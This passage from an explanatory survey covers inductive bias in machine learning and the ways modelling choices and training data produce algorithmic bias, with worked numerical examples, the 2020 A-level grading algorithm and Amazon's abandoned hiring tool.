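The resulting weights are about (0.83, 1.67), and the applicant scores 0.83. The employee in the records scores 4.17 instead of 5, because the penalty makes the weights smaller than an exact fit requires. If the developers instead put a very light penalty on the absolute size of the weights, they get almost exactly (0, 2.5). Degrees then have no effect on the score, so the applicant scores 0.

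The optimiser, the procedure that searches for the weights, can add a preference that nobody specified. Gradient descent starts from some weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For the squared error (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², that direction is always a multiple of (1, 2), because a change in w₂ affects the prediction twice as much as the same change in w₁. If both weights start at zero, they therefore stay on the line (t, 2t). With a step size of 0.05, they move from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and approach (1, 2), where the error is zero. The weights (5, 0) also give no error, but gradient descent cannot reach them from zero.

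Of all the solutions, (1, 2) has the smallest sum of squared weights, 5 compared with 25 for (5, 0). Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Zhang and colleagues that, for any linear model with at least as many features as examples, gradient descent finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, provided the weights start at zero.

Which solution is smallest depends on the units. If the developers record experience in half-years, the equation becomes w₁ + 4w₂ = 5, and gradient descent from zero gives a degree a weight of 5/17. The same applicant now scores about 0.29.

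Pretraining changes the starting point, because developers first train the model on other data, usually a large general collection, and then continue with their own. Suppose a vendor starts from weights learned from another company's records, 3 for a degree and 0.5 for each year. Gradient descent moves them along (1, 2) as before and stops at (3.2, 0.9). The applicant scores 3.2, and 3 of those points come from the other company's records.

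| Choice | Weight of a degree | Weight of a year | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record degrees only | 5 | none | 5 |
| Record experience only | none | 2.5 | 0 |
| Make both features share a weight | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Penalise squared weights | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Lightly penalise absolute weights | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from zero | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient descent from zero, experience in half-years | 0.29 | 2.35 | 0.29 |
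| Gradient descent from another company's weights | 3.2 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

Pretraining can give a large network more than a starting point. Wilson describes it as learning to learn, and cites a language model that was trained only to complete text but forecast numerical series competitively with purpose-built models. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss networks that, after training on the output of randomly generated programs, could predict new sequences without any change to their weights. By the counting argument, the training data do not determine the predictions for unseen inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that the synthetic data cannot fully explain the networks' success, and that researchers should look for a suitable bias that was there before any training.

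### How much the optimiser matters in large networks

The one-employee example makes it seem that gradient descent determines which rule a learner finds, and many researchers have likewise credited it with the success of deep learning. Large networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. These researchers argue that this procedure steers the network towards rules that generalise.

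Wilson doubts that the optimiser plays a major role in generalisation. Geiping and colleagues (2021) trained large networks on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness of sampling batches, and the networks did nearly as well as those trained with it. Chiang and colleagues (2022) drew weights at random, without using gradients, until some fitted the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way.

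Guessing gives a similar result in the one-employee example. Suppose the developers draw both weights from a bell curve centred on zero and keep only the pairs that satisfy the equation. Those pairs are scattered along the line of solutions, but their average is exactly (1, 2). The preference for small weights now comes from the bell curve rather than gradient descent.

A large network's inductive bias depends on how many settings of the weights produce each rule. Wilson's explanation for why such networks generalise is that, among the settings that fit the data, those that generalise well vastly outnumber those that do not. Consistent with this, Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, in wide networks, functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large share of the possible settings.

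*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces the preference for simplicity to one part of the architecture, the activation function, which transforms the output of each unit. The most common one, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When the researchers replaced ReLU with other functions, gradient descent often found much more complex rules. So the architecture and the distribution of the weights seem to matter more than the optimiser, though Wilson accepts that a good optimiser can still improve generalisation.

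### Why a perfect fit need not be overfitting

Large networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well on new cases, although textbooks warn that a model with no error on its training data has probably overfitted. Researchers call this benign interpolation. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the experiment that drew attention to it, in which Zhang and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels in a standard collection of photographs with random ones. Common types of network fitted the random labels almost perfectly, even though there was nothing to learn, and did badly on new photographs. With the true labels, the same networks had low error on both the training photographs and new ones.

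If training could reach only a small set of rules, the guarantees for small hypothesis spaces would explain why the networks generalise, but a small set would not contain a close fit to random labels. Explicit penalties do not explain it either, because the networks did only slightly worse when Zhang and colleagues switched off three common methods of discouraging complexity.

Errors in the labels make the puzzle harder. Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong in a way that no rule can predict. A network that fits them all has no training error, but its error on new cases with equally unreliable labels must be at least 10%. The gap between the two errors will stay at ten percentage points or more however many examples the developers add, so a theory that explains good generalisation by showing that this gap becomes small cannot explain this case.

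Wilson argues that the puzzle needs no new theory. Benign interpolation occurs when a learner has a flexible hypothesis space, must fit the data, and favours simple rules among those that fit. Wilson demonstrates this with a polynomial that has powers up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is that line, because the higher powers would only add to the penalty. If the data are pure noise, nothing simpler fits, so the curve uses the higher powers to pass through every point.

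Bartlett and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Sterkenburg and colleagues, analysed linear models and simplified networks. They found that when the data mix a pattern with noise, the fitted rule can combine a smooth part, which is useful for prediction, with a spiky part, which fits the noisy points and does little harm elsewhere.

As developers add weights to a model, its error on new cases may fall, rise until the model can only just fit the training data, and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. There are few perfect fits to the training data at that peak but many once the model has more weights, so a preference for simple fits can then make more difference.

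Wilson's formal account uses a bound in which some rules count for more than others. Before seeing the data, someone gives each rule h a weight P(h), and the weights add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples. If every rule in a finite hypothesis space Ω gets the same weight, ln(1/P(h)) is just ln|Ω|, the term in the guarantee for finite spaces. With unequal weights, some rules get a useful guarantee even if the space is infinite.

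Wilson gives more weight to rules with shorter descriptions. If a file of C bits is enough to specify a rule h, the rule's weight P(h) satisfies ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C. With 50,000 training examples, if a trained network compresses to 800 bits, there is a 95% probability that its error on new cases is at most 7.6 percentage points above its training error. The margin rises to 23.6 points at 8,000 bits and to over 700 points at 8 million bits, which guarantees nothing because error cannot exceed 100%.

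The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so even a huge network can have a good guarantee if it compresses well. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) applied a bound of this kind to a network with millions of weights trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They showed that, with at least 95% probability, the network would misclassify at most 16.6% of new photographs. Wilson adds that, after training and compression, larger networks can take up less memory than smaller ones, for reasons that researchers do not yet fully understand.

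### The dispute over simplicity

Sterkenburg and colleagues think explanations like Wilson's leave a gap. The older theorems link generalisation to the simplicity of a class of rules, meaning that the class can fit few labellings. The guarantee would be the same even if every rule in the class were long and complicated. The newer accounts call a single rule simple because it has small weights or a short description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects such properties with generalisation. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle, Occam's razor.

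Wilson's bound applies to single rules, so it looks like a counterexample. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that it is tight only if the rules that fit the data are also compressible, which is an assumption about the problem. Wilson's own account supports them, since it allows any weights fixed in advance. Someone who gave the most weight to convoluted rules would get an equally good guarantee for a convoluted rule that fitted the data. The guarantee comes from a high prior weight together with a good fit, and a short description is only one possible reason for a high weight.

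Once a trained network has compressed well, though, the bound is a real guarantee about that network. It requires independent examples from a stable source, but no belief that the world is simple. It does not explain why training so often finds a rule that is both compressible and accurate, and Sterkenburg and colleagues seem to be right about that.

Another difficulty is how to measure simplicity. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that any computable method of prediction favours simplicity on some measure. This follows from a standard correspondence between probabilities and codes, which gives an item with probability P a code of about log₂(1/P) bits. Suppose a developer gives a prior probability of 1/2 to the rule "reject everyone who has taken a career break" and 1/1,024 to "accept anyone with a degree and experience". The matching code describes the first rule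 in one bit and the second in ten, so the rejection rule counts as simpler only because the developer already favoured it.

Ebtekar and colleagues concede this, and call simplicity a catch-all term for any preference people have. They defend a bias towards short programs on other grounds. Their starting point is Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ):

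M(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−ℓᵢ) νᵢ(x)

Here νᵢ(x) is the probability that program i assigns to the data x. The sum is at least as large as any of its terms, so if loss is −log₂ of the probability assigned to what happened, M's total loss exceeds program i's by at most ℓᵢ bits. For a 100-bit program, the excess is at most 100 bits, however long the data go on.

A useful program may be very long, in which case this guarantee is weak. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let the programs consult everything the predictor's owner already has, such as stored files and the web, which they call an information vantage point. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a command to download it is short, and the same is true of a long program that someone has already published. They prove that a rival can beat this version of the predictor only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the data that is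 missing from the vantage point. This result holds up to a constant that depends on the choice of reference computer.

Ebtekar and colleagues' approach suggests an answer to the puzzle of the 19 numbers, where f₁(x) = x and a contrived cubic, f₂, both fitted three observations. A short program can settle on f₁ after learning only that 4 maps to 4. A program could pick out f₂ before seeing all three observations only if it already contained information equivalent to them. Ebtekar and colleagues call f₁ more accessible, without claiming that it is simpler in some absolute sense.

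The theorem gives only a relative guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues say that the method may predict badly, but that no realistic alternative will do much better. Accessibility also has nothing to do with fairness. They count a method as accessible if it is simple or already established, and recruiters' old habit of rejecting people with career breaks could be both.

Sterkenburg raises a different objection, that nobody can run Solomonoff induction. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence of zeros and ones that the predictor never learns. At each step, the program writes a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A universal predictor would have to learn every sequence that a program can generate, so no computer can run one.

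Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and treat the method as an ideal that real systems might approximate. But Sterkenburg shows that, with a suitable choice of reference computer and time limits, every usable method counts as an approximation. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore gives a developer little help in choosing between two methods. The vantage point narrows the choice of reference computer somewhat, because the owner's information is a matter of fact, but the developer still can't tell from it which of the two methods will do better on 600 records.

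Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap they describe. One is to assume that the world is simple, but they find so general a claim hard to believe, and someone who infers it from the success of machine learning cannot then use it to explain that success. People may also produce simple data by the way they collect and classify things. Or a bias may suit some subjects and not others. Photographs, for example, have particular statistical regularities that deep networks may be well suited to exploit. Researchers can test this last idea by changing the strength of the bias and seeing where performance drops.

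### Tasks where a simplicity bias hurts

Teney and colleagues ran such a test on more than 20 datasets. For each task, they optimized a new activation function made of about 50 straight segments, which could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to reduce the network's error on held-out data. They measured a network's complexity by how much its output rose and fell along straight lines between training examples.

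On four standard image datasets, the new functions made little difference to how well networks classified the images. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth curve very close to one that engineers already use. Teney and colleagues suggest that years of trial and error on image tasks had already led researchers to a nearly optimal design.

The results changed when the network had to give the class of the same images as a number on a scale, so that a picture of a seven should produce the output 7. The new functions now clearly improved accuracy, and more complex networks tended to be more accurate. In arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 27, a network with a learned function reached high accuracy about ten times faster than one with ReLU. One function designed for 22 arithmetic tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy,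 compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

The findings on tables matter most for hiring and lending, where data usually come as rows of facts about people. Neural networks often do worse on tables than decision trees, which split cases by thresholds such as "more than three years' experience". A small change in one column can change the right answer a lot, and smooth functions represent such jumps badly. The learned functions closed the average gap between networks and trees across 16 datasets. But the best level of complexity varied, and the simple ReLU networks did quite well on some tables.

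The search tailored the new functions to each dataset, so some of the gains might come from the extra tuning. But the same tuning barely helped with image classification, which suggests that the mismatch between bias and task was real. Teney and colleagues used small networks of a basic type, and they accept that a simplicity bias works very well on average. They also found networks that were equally complex by their measure but differed in accuracy, so the new functions must have changed something besides complexity.

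Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied OpenAI's CLIP models, larger networks that learn to match images with text. They varied the bias by smoothing the activation function or rescaling signals inside the network. They measured simplicity by comparing a network's sensitivity to gradual changes across an image with its sensitivity to fine detail.

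In one CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a stronger bias raised average accuracy on the original test and two newer versions of it from 90.7% to 92.1%. The same change made the model easier to fool. Under one attack, which alters pixels slightly to cause mistakes, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 26.6%. Most of the other attacks showed a similar pattern. For photographs of wild animals, which contain more fine detail, a milder increase in the bias worked best. So even for image tasks, developers cannot choose the right strength without knowing what inputs the system will face.

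Chang and colleagues also tried an adapted version of Teney and colleagues' measure on that model. Its value stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 at every setting, while Chang and colleagues' own measure rose from 1.59 to 2.42, so whether the model had become simpler depended on the measure.

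## Bias from modelling choices

Developers choose how strongly to push a model towards simple or typical answers, which variables to include, how to count errors and what data to test on. These choices affect which people the model makes mistakes about, and they can favour one group over another even if the training data are accurate.

### Shrinking estimates towards the average

Smoothing and penalties on large weights are two common sources of algorithmic processing bias. Both pull a model's estimates towards typical values, which reduces the estimates' variance, or how much they would change if they came from a different sample.

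Suppose one feature of the hiring tool is the average rating, out of 100, of past employees from an applicant's college. The average for all colleges is 50. Only nine past employees came from one small college. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 6, so the average of nine has a variance of 36/9 = 4.

For any estimator θ̂ of a true value θ, the bias-variance decomposition is

E(θ̂ − θ)² = (E θ̂ − θ)² + E(θ̂ − E θ̂)²

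where E means the average over all the samples one might have drawn. The left side is the mean squared error. On the right are the square of the statistical bias and the variance. To derive the formula, split each error into θ̂ − E θ̂ and E θ̂ − θ, then square the sum. The cross term disappears because θ̂ − E θ̂ averages zero. For predictions of individual people's ratings there is a further term, the random variation that no model can predict.

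The plain sample average has no bias, so its mean squared error is 4 whatever the college's true average is. Suppose the developers halve the distance between the sample average and 50. This reduces the variance to 1 but adds a bias of half the distance between the college's true average and 50. If the true average is 52, the bias is −1 and the error is 1 + 1 = 2. If the true average is 56, the bias is −3 and the error is 9 + 1 = 10. Halving lowers the error for colleges whose true average is within about 3.5 points of 50 and raises it for the rest.

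The developers cannot tell from nine ratings which kind of college this is, so they might choose the amount of shrinkage that gives the lowest average error over all colleges. Let v be the variance of a college's sample average, and τ² the average squared deviation of the colleges' true averages from 50. The best share of the observed deviation to keep is then

w = τ² / (τ² + v)

If τ² is 4, the small college's estimate keeps half its deviation. A college with 900 past employees has v = 0.04, and its estimate keeps 99%. If both colleges have a true average of 56, the estimates average about 55.9 for the large one and 53 for the small one. Applicants from the small college lose three points because the company has hired few people from there.

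Danks and London, in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, say that many, perhaps most, cases of processing bias are deliberate in this way. Developers accept the bias to protect a model from noisy or anomalous data. In the college example, they are right to do so if they want the lowest average error, but that goal is itself a modelling choice.

### Minimising the average error

Suppose a tool will classify 1,000 people, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one, and the developers have two candidate models.

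| Model | Error rate, large group | Error rate, small group | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 45 + 40 = 85 |
| B | 9% | 9% | 81 + 9 = 90 |

A learner that minimises total errors will choose A, although A is wrong about two in five people in the small group. This choice is reasonable if every person's error counts equally, because A makes fewer errors. Someone who did not know which group they belonged to would also prefer A, with an 8.5% risk of error, to B, with 9%. But people usually do know their group, and nearly half of A's errors fall on a tenth of the people. Counting each error in the small group as 1.2 errors would also be enough to reverse the choice, giving B a total of about 92 and A about 93.

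Stinson (2022) argues in *Fuck the Algorithm* that developers often treat maximising average accuracy as an obvious goal when it is a choice. It makes sense if people cluster around one typical value, but less so if they form several clusters or the distribution has long tails. One of Stinson's examples is k-means, a standard method that sorts data points into k clusters by placing k centres as close to the points as possible overall. If k is 2 and the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, k-means may put both centres inside the large group. When Ghadiri and colleagues (2021) slightly changed what the method minimises, each group got its own centre. The data were the same, so in this case the bias came from the algorithm.

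Other design goals can have a similar effect, and Suresh and Guttag cite two experiments on this kind of learning bias. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2019) trained models with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. The technique also limited the influence of underrepresented examples, and the models became less accurate on them. Hooker and colleagues found that compressing a model can widen performance gaps, because a model with limited capacity retains information about the most frequent features. A developer could adopt either technique for good reasons without noticing the effect on a small group.

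### Removing a protected attribute

If the hiring tool uses an applicant's sex, that is one form of algorithmic focus bias. Deleting the column for sex from the data may not prevent this, because other columns can act as proxies for sex.

Almost any variable can be a proxy for a trait such as ethnicity. Stinson calculates from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order but could not hire teachers fast enough, so pupils at the end of the alphabet waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Most of those whose names began with Z were Chinese-Canadian, so the delay disproportionately affected one ethnic group even though the boards did not use ethnicity to assign pupils.

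A proxy can preserve part of a bias after the column it stands in for is removed. Suppose half of the company's past employees are women, and supervisors rated women one point lower than men for equal work. Career breaks have no effect of their own on the ratings, but 40% of the women and 10% of the men have taken one. A tool trained on these ratings that can use sex scores women one point lower than men for equal work. Without that column, the tool still scores people with a career break 0.4 points lower than the others, because 80% of them are women, compared with 40% of everyone else. As a result, women score 0.12 points lower than men on average.

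Deletion removes most of the gap here because a career break is a weak clue to someone's sex. If the remaining columns together revealed each person's sex with 95% confidence, women would still score 0.81 points lower. Deletion also disadvantages men with career breaks, who now score 0.4 points below other men.

Whether deletion reduces accuracy depends on what the predictions are compared with. In the career-break example, deleting sex adds 0.22 to the mean squared error against the supervisors' ratings, so developers who test on those ratings will see a loss. But when the predictions are compared with the work people actually did, the error due to the slanted ratings falls from 0.5 to 0.28. If the ratings were instead accurate, perhaps because women got worse assignments and achieved less, the 0.22 would be a real loss of accuracy.

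Danks and London describe a harder case, in which gender is correlated with a trait T that affects job performance. Nobody would object to an employer who used T, but T is hard to measure, so the question is whether the tool may use gender instead. Doing so seems to violate the norm against judging job performance by gender, yet here gender is only a proxy for a legitimate trait. Danks and London leave the question open.

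The answer may depend partly on how good the proxy is. If 60% of men and 40% of women have the trait, a tool that predicts it from gender is right 60% of the time, and it favours men who lack the trait over women who have it. A rough work test with 70% accuracy would be better, and the employer would be judging people on something they did. So an employer who says the trait is too hard to measure should have to show that no such test exists. If none does, the disagreement is about whether it is wrong to judge people by their gender even when that makes predictions more accurate, which can't be settled by measurement.

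### One model for groups that differ

Aggregation bias arises when a single model is fitted to groups in which the same input predicts different outcomes. Suppose each year of experience adds 2 points to performance for 900 people and nothing for another 100, and the groups are otherwise alike. A single line fitted to everyone gives 1.8 points per year, which is slightly too low for the large group and far too high for the small one.

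Suresh and Guttag describe a project in which Patton and colleagues studied Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. General language tools misread the posts, because some emojis and hashtags had local meanings and some apparently aggressive phrases were lyrics by a local rapper. The researchers hired people from the community to interpret the posts.

In the earlier example of 900 and 100 people, training a separate model for each group might achieve error rates of 5% and 9%, for a total of 54 errors, fewer than either A or B. But a model trained on only 100 people has high variance. Suresh and Guttag mention methods that fall between a single model, which applies the large group's pattern to the small group, and separate models, which learn each group's pattern independently. These methods learn related models together while allowing for differences between groups.

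These methods conflict with the advice to delete protected attributes. Suresh and Guttag say that methods that try to make predictions independently of group membership will probably not fix aggregation bias. In medicine, the same condition can present differently in women and men, so a model that cannot use sex may be worse for both.

### The choice of test set and metric

Developers choose between models by testing them, so a poor test can leave a bias undetected. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this evaluation bias with commercial face analysis, which Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found to be far less accurate on dark-skinned women. These women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common benchmarks. If a system got 30% of their faces wrong and 1% of all others, its overall error rate on the benchmark with 4.4% would be 2.3%, and a buyer who saw only that figure would not know about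 the higher error rate for dark-skinned women.

Even with representative test data, an overall figure can hide a small group's errors. The metric also determines which mistakes count. Suresh and Guttag note that in predictive policing, the police may want few false negatives, to avoid missing high-risk people, while the communities they police may want few false positives. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that developers can introduce bias when they tune a model's settings for overall accuracy, since the test then influences the model itself as well as what people believe about it.

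### The 2020 A-level algorithm

A-levels are the exams that most English students take at 18 and that universities use for admission. The government cancelled them in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. The teachers were optimistic, and their estimates would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9%, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Ministers wanted results similar to those of earlier years, so Ofqual built a model to adjust the grades.

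For each school, subject and grade, the model predicted the share of students who would get that grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share at that school in previous years, and q and p are the shares expected nationally from the earlier exam results of the current and previous students, respectively. The factor r is lower when fewer students have such results on record. In Ofqual's example, 19.7% of a school's past students had got an A or better. The current students had slightly better earlier results, which added 3.0 percentage points, so P was 22.7%. The school had 35 students, and the top eight in the teachers' ranking provisionally got an A or better. A final step adjusted the grade boundaries nationally.

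In large classes, then, the teachers' rankings affected a student's grade but their grade estimates did not. Stinson attributes the bias to the model, since the records of past results were complete. Stinson considers it unfair to tie each class so closely to its school's history, because a grade is supposed to reflect individual achievement. At a school with no previous A*, P could rise above zero if the current students had better earlier results, so Stinson slightly overstates the problem in saying that no student there could get an A*. In a class of 35, though, P would have to reach about 1.4% before even the top student provisionally got one. Like the graduates of the small college, outstanding students at weak schools were disadvantaged because the estimate was drawn towards what was typical.

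The model did not work for small classes, whose past results vary too much from year to year. Ofqual measured class size by a type of average of current and past entries. Students in classes smaller than 5 got their teachers' grades, and those in classes larger than 15 got the model's grades. Between those sizes, the weight on the teachers' grades fell steadily as class size rose.

The regulator had considered a rule closer to the shrinkage formula, with a weight of 6/(N + 6) on the teachers' grades for a class of size N. It rejected that rule because teachers' grades would have kept a noticeable influence in quite large classes, and a cut-off would have treated classes on either side of it very differently.

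| Class size | Weight on teachers' grades, adopted rule | Weight on teachers' grades, rejected rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 38% |
| 15 | 0% | 29% |
| 30 | 0% | 17% |

The adopted rule left teachers' grades unchanged in small classes. Because teachers were optimistic, this favoured subjects where small classes were common. In Latin, 72% of schools had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of students with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In mathematics, 9% of schools had classes that small, and the share was 0.4 points above the prediction.

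The algorithm lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised about 2.2%. Compared with 2019, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent (private) schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. FFT Education Datalab (2020), which analyses school statistics, estimated that about one in ten A-level entries at independent schools was in a class of five or fewer, a higher share than at other types of school. About two-fifths of independent school entries were in classes of 15 or fewer, though the same was true of one category of state school. FFT Education Datalab's working hypothesis was that small classes contributed to the independent schools' gain, but it accepted that changes in the students or their choice of subjects could also have contributed. Channel 4 News (2020) concluded that public data could not show how much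 of the gap came from the algorithm.

The choice of metric affects this comparison too. Independent schools started from a much higher share of top grades, 43.9%, so their relative gain was 10.7%, hardly more than the comprehensives' 10.1%. Even in relative terms, the colleges gained only 1.5%. The results for Latin and mathematics are strong evidence that the small-class rule raised grades, but they do not show how much of the independent schools' gain came from that rule.

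After protests, the government abandoned the algorithm and gave students the grades their teachers had assigned. The gap between independent and state schools then widened. Tes (2020) reported that the share of A* grades had risen since 2019 by around 11 percentage points at independent schools and 6 at state schools. The algorithm had lowered teachers' optimistic grades, though unevenly, and independent schools gained even more without it than with it.

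Ofqual found no evidence of bias for or against either sex or any ethnic group. It tested whether each group's results kept the same relationship to those of earlier years. A later analysis, reported by Schools Week (2020), found that the algorithm's grades would have matched earlier patterns more closely than the final grades did, although the differences were small. A model that passes this test can still give many individuals the wrong grade, and it will reproduce any unfairness in the earlier results.

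The accuracy tests were also lenient. Ofqual reported that in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects it tested on 2019 data, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the actual result. It had left out schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject. Teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual took the rankings from the actual exam results, which made the task easier. A prediction of B for a student who earned an A also counted as accurate, although a student can lose a university place over one grade.

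### Using one bias to offset another

The A-level algorithm was an attempt to cancel one bias with another. Danks and London recommend this when a bias in the training data is known but can't be removed. If supervisors always rate women one point too low, the developers can add a point to women's ratings, and the system as a whole will be unbiased even though the ratings and the correction are each biased.

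Correcting a bias requires knowing its size and source. If only half of a one-point gap comes from unfair marking, adding a full point overcorrects by half a point. Ofqual knew that teachers were optimistic on average, but not how optimistic the teachers at each school were, so its correction was roughly right for the country but wrong for many students.

When a correction is applied to only some people, keeping the overall result on target may require overcorrecting for the others. Ofqual considered lowering grades in large classes further to offset the optimistic grades left in small ones, which would have kept the national total on target. It decided against this because the grades in large classes would then have been too harsh. Instead, the national share of grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points.

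Developers can also compensate by departing from one standard to meet another. Danks and London give the example of an autonomous weapon with a module that stops it from firing near a protected historical site, even if this makes its mission less likely to succeed. They also suggest that developers might train a healthcare model on data that reflect the distribution people want rather than the existing one. This would deliberately make the model statistically biased to avoid perpetuating an unjust situation. People with different views of what is just will disagree about whether this is a correction.

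In fairness-constrained training, developers compensate for bias during learning by minimising error subject to a rule, such as equal error rates for two groups. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, derived the best possible decisions under several such constraints and found cases where constraints meant to increase fairness made certain subgroups significantly worse off.

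Requiring equal average error rates across groups could make a tool worse for some members of a group. Suppose a tool has an error rate of 9% for men and 12% for women. Among women, the rate is 10% for the four-fifths without career breaks and 20% for the rest. Retraining the tool to equalize error rates between men and women could change these two rates to 4% and 29%. The overall rate for women would then be 9%, equal to the men's, but the tool would make many more errors for women with career breaks.

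A fairness constraint can also achieve equality by making people worse off. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that fairness measures often do this, either by harming every group or by bringing the better-off group down. In the earlier example of 900 and 100 people, a rule requiring strictly equal error rates would allow model B, which has a 9% error rate for both groups. It would forbid the pair of models with error rates of 5% for the large group and 9% for the small one, although the large group would be better off and the small group no worse off than with model B.

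Mittelstadt and colleagues (2023) instead proposed "levelling up", which sets minimum standards that a system must meet for each group. A limit of 10% on every group's error rate would rule out model A and permit the pair. Someone still has to decide where to set the limit and which groups it protects. A limit on the error rate for women as a whole would not have helped the women with career breaks.

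## Bias from training data

In Suresh and Guttag's example, adding records of women fixed a medical researcher's heart-attack detector but not her co-worker's hiring model, whose labels came from assessors who rated women unfairly. The bias-variance decomposition explains why the hiring model did not improve. Suppose a model estimates women's average suitability from n ratings with a standard deviation of 2. If the ratings are right on average, the mean squared error is 4/n, which falls from 0.25 with 16 women to 0.0025 with 1,600. If the assessors rate women one point too low on average, the error is 1 + 4/n. The same increase in data lowers it only from 1.25 to 1.0025, and it can't fall below 1 because more data reduce only the variance.

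Suresh and Guttag point out that anyone who fixes a dataset by changing the sample is assuming that its features and labels are acceptable. Choosing new labels is probably a mistake if the problem is that some people are missing from the data.

### Historical bias

Data can have historical bias even when the sampling and measurement are perfect, because the world they describe is unequal. One example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words and are computed from large collections of text. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) describes how Bolukbasi and colleagues used an embedding to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" and got "homemaker". Embeddings trained on text from a particular decade reflect that decade's biases. The web-scale text used to train today's language models, covered in a later section, raises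 the same problem.

The best-known case in hiring is a tool that Amazon abandoned. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had started building it in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The developers trained it on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways, and it disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

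A shortage of women in the data need not by itself teach a model to prefer men, though people often explain this case that way. If 5% of 8,000 male applicants and 5% of 2,000 female applicants had succeeded, the word "women's" would not help predict success. A tool that learned from past hiring decisions would mark the word down if recruiters had favoured men, or if a smaller share of women had the experience that Amazon wanted. A tool that scored CVs by their resemblance to earlier ones might mark it down because it was rare. The public account does not show which of these happened, and each would need a different fix.

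Whether historical bias does harm also depends on what the model is trained to predict. *Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) cites research showing that women in pain received less effective relief than men, with fewer opioid prescriptions and more antidepressants. A model trained to predict what doctors usually prescribe will repeat this pattern, even if the prescription records are accurate. A model trained to predict which treatment relieves pain is more likely to avoid it, provided enough women in the data received each treatment.

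### Representation bias

Suresh and Guttag describe three ways in which a dataset can fail to represent the people a model is used on. First, it may describe the wrong population, as when developers use data from Boston thirty years ago for a model of Boston today. Second, it may describe the right population but contain few members of some group. Even in a perfect sample of adults aged 18 to 40, pregnant people might make up only 5%, so a model has less data about them to learn from. Third, the sampling may be uneven. A hospital's data on an infectious disease may cover only people ill enough for further screening, although the model is meant for all adults.

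ImageNet is a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its makers intended it to cover natural images in general, but about 45% of the photographs come from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Shankar and colleagues found that a classifier trained on ImageNet was much worse at recognising some categories, such as "bridegroom", in photographs from Pakistan or India.

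More recent projects still have these problems. Arias-Duart and colleagues looked for bias in the data of AI4HealthyAging, a Spanish research programme on diseases of old age. Most participants lived in cities, because the hospitals were there. One study recruited from a private hospital, whose patients tend to be wealthier. The healthy volunteers were younger on average than the patients, since older people without the diseases were hard to find.

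The age gap could be particularly misleading. A model trained on these people could identify many patients just by estimating their age, and testing it on held-back data from the same study would not reveal the mistake, because those data would have the same gap. Arias-Duart and colleagues relied on interviews and limited information about the datasets rather than tests of trained models, so they show where errors could enter but not how large they would be.

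### Face analysis since *Gender Shades*

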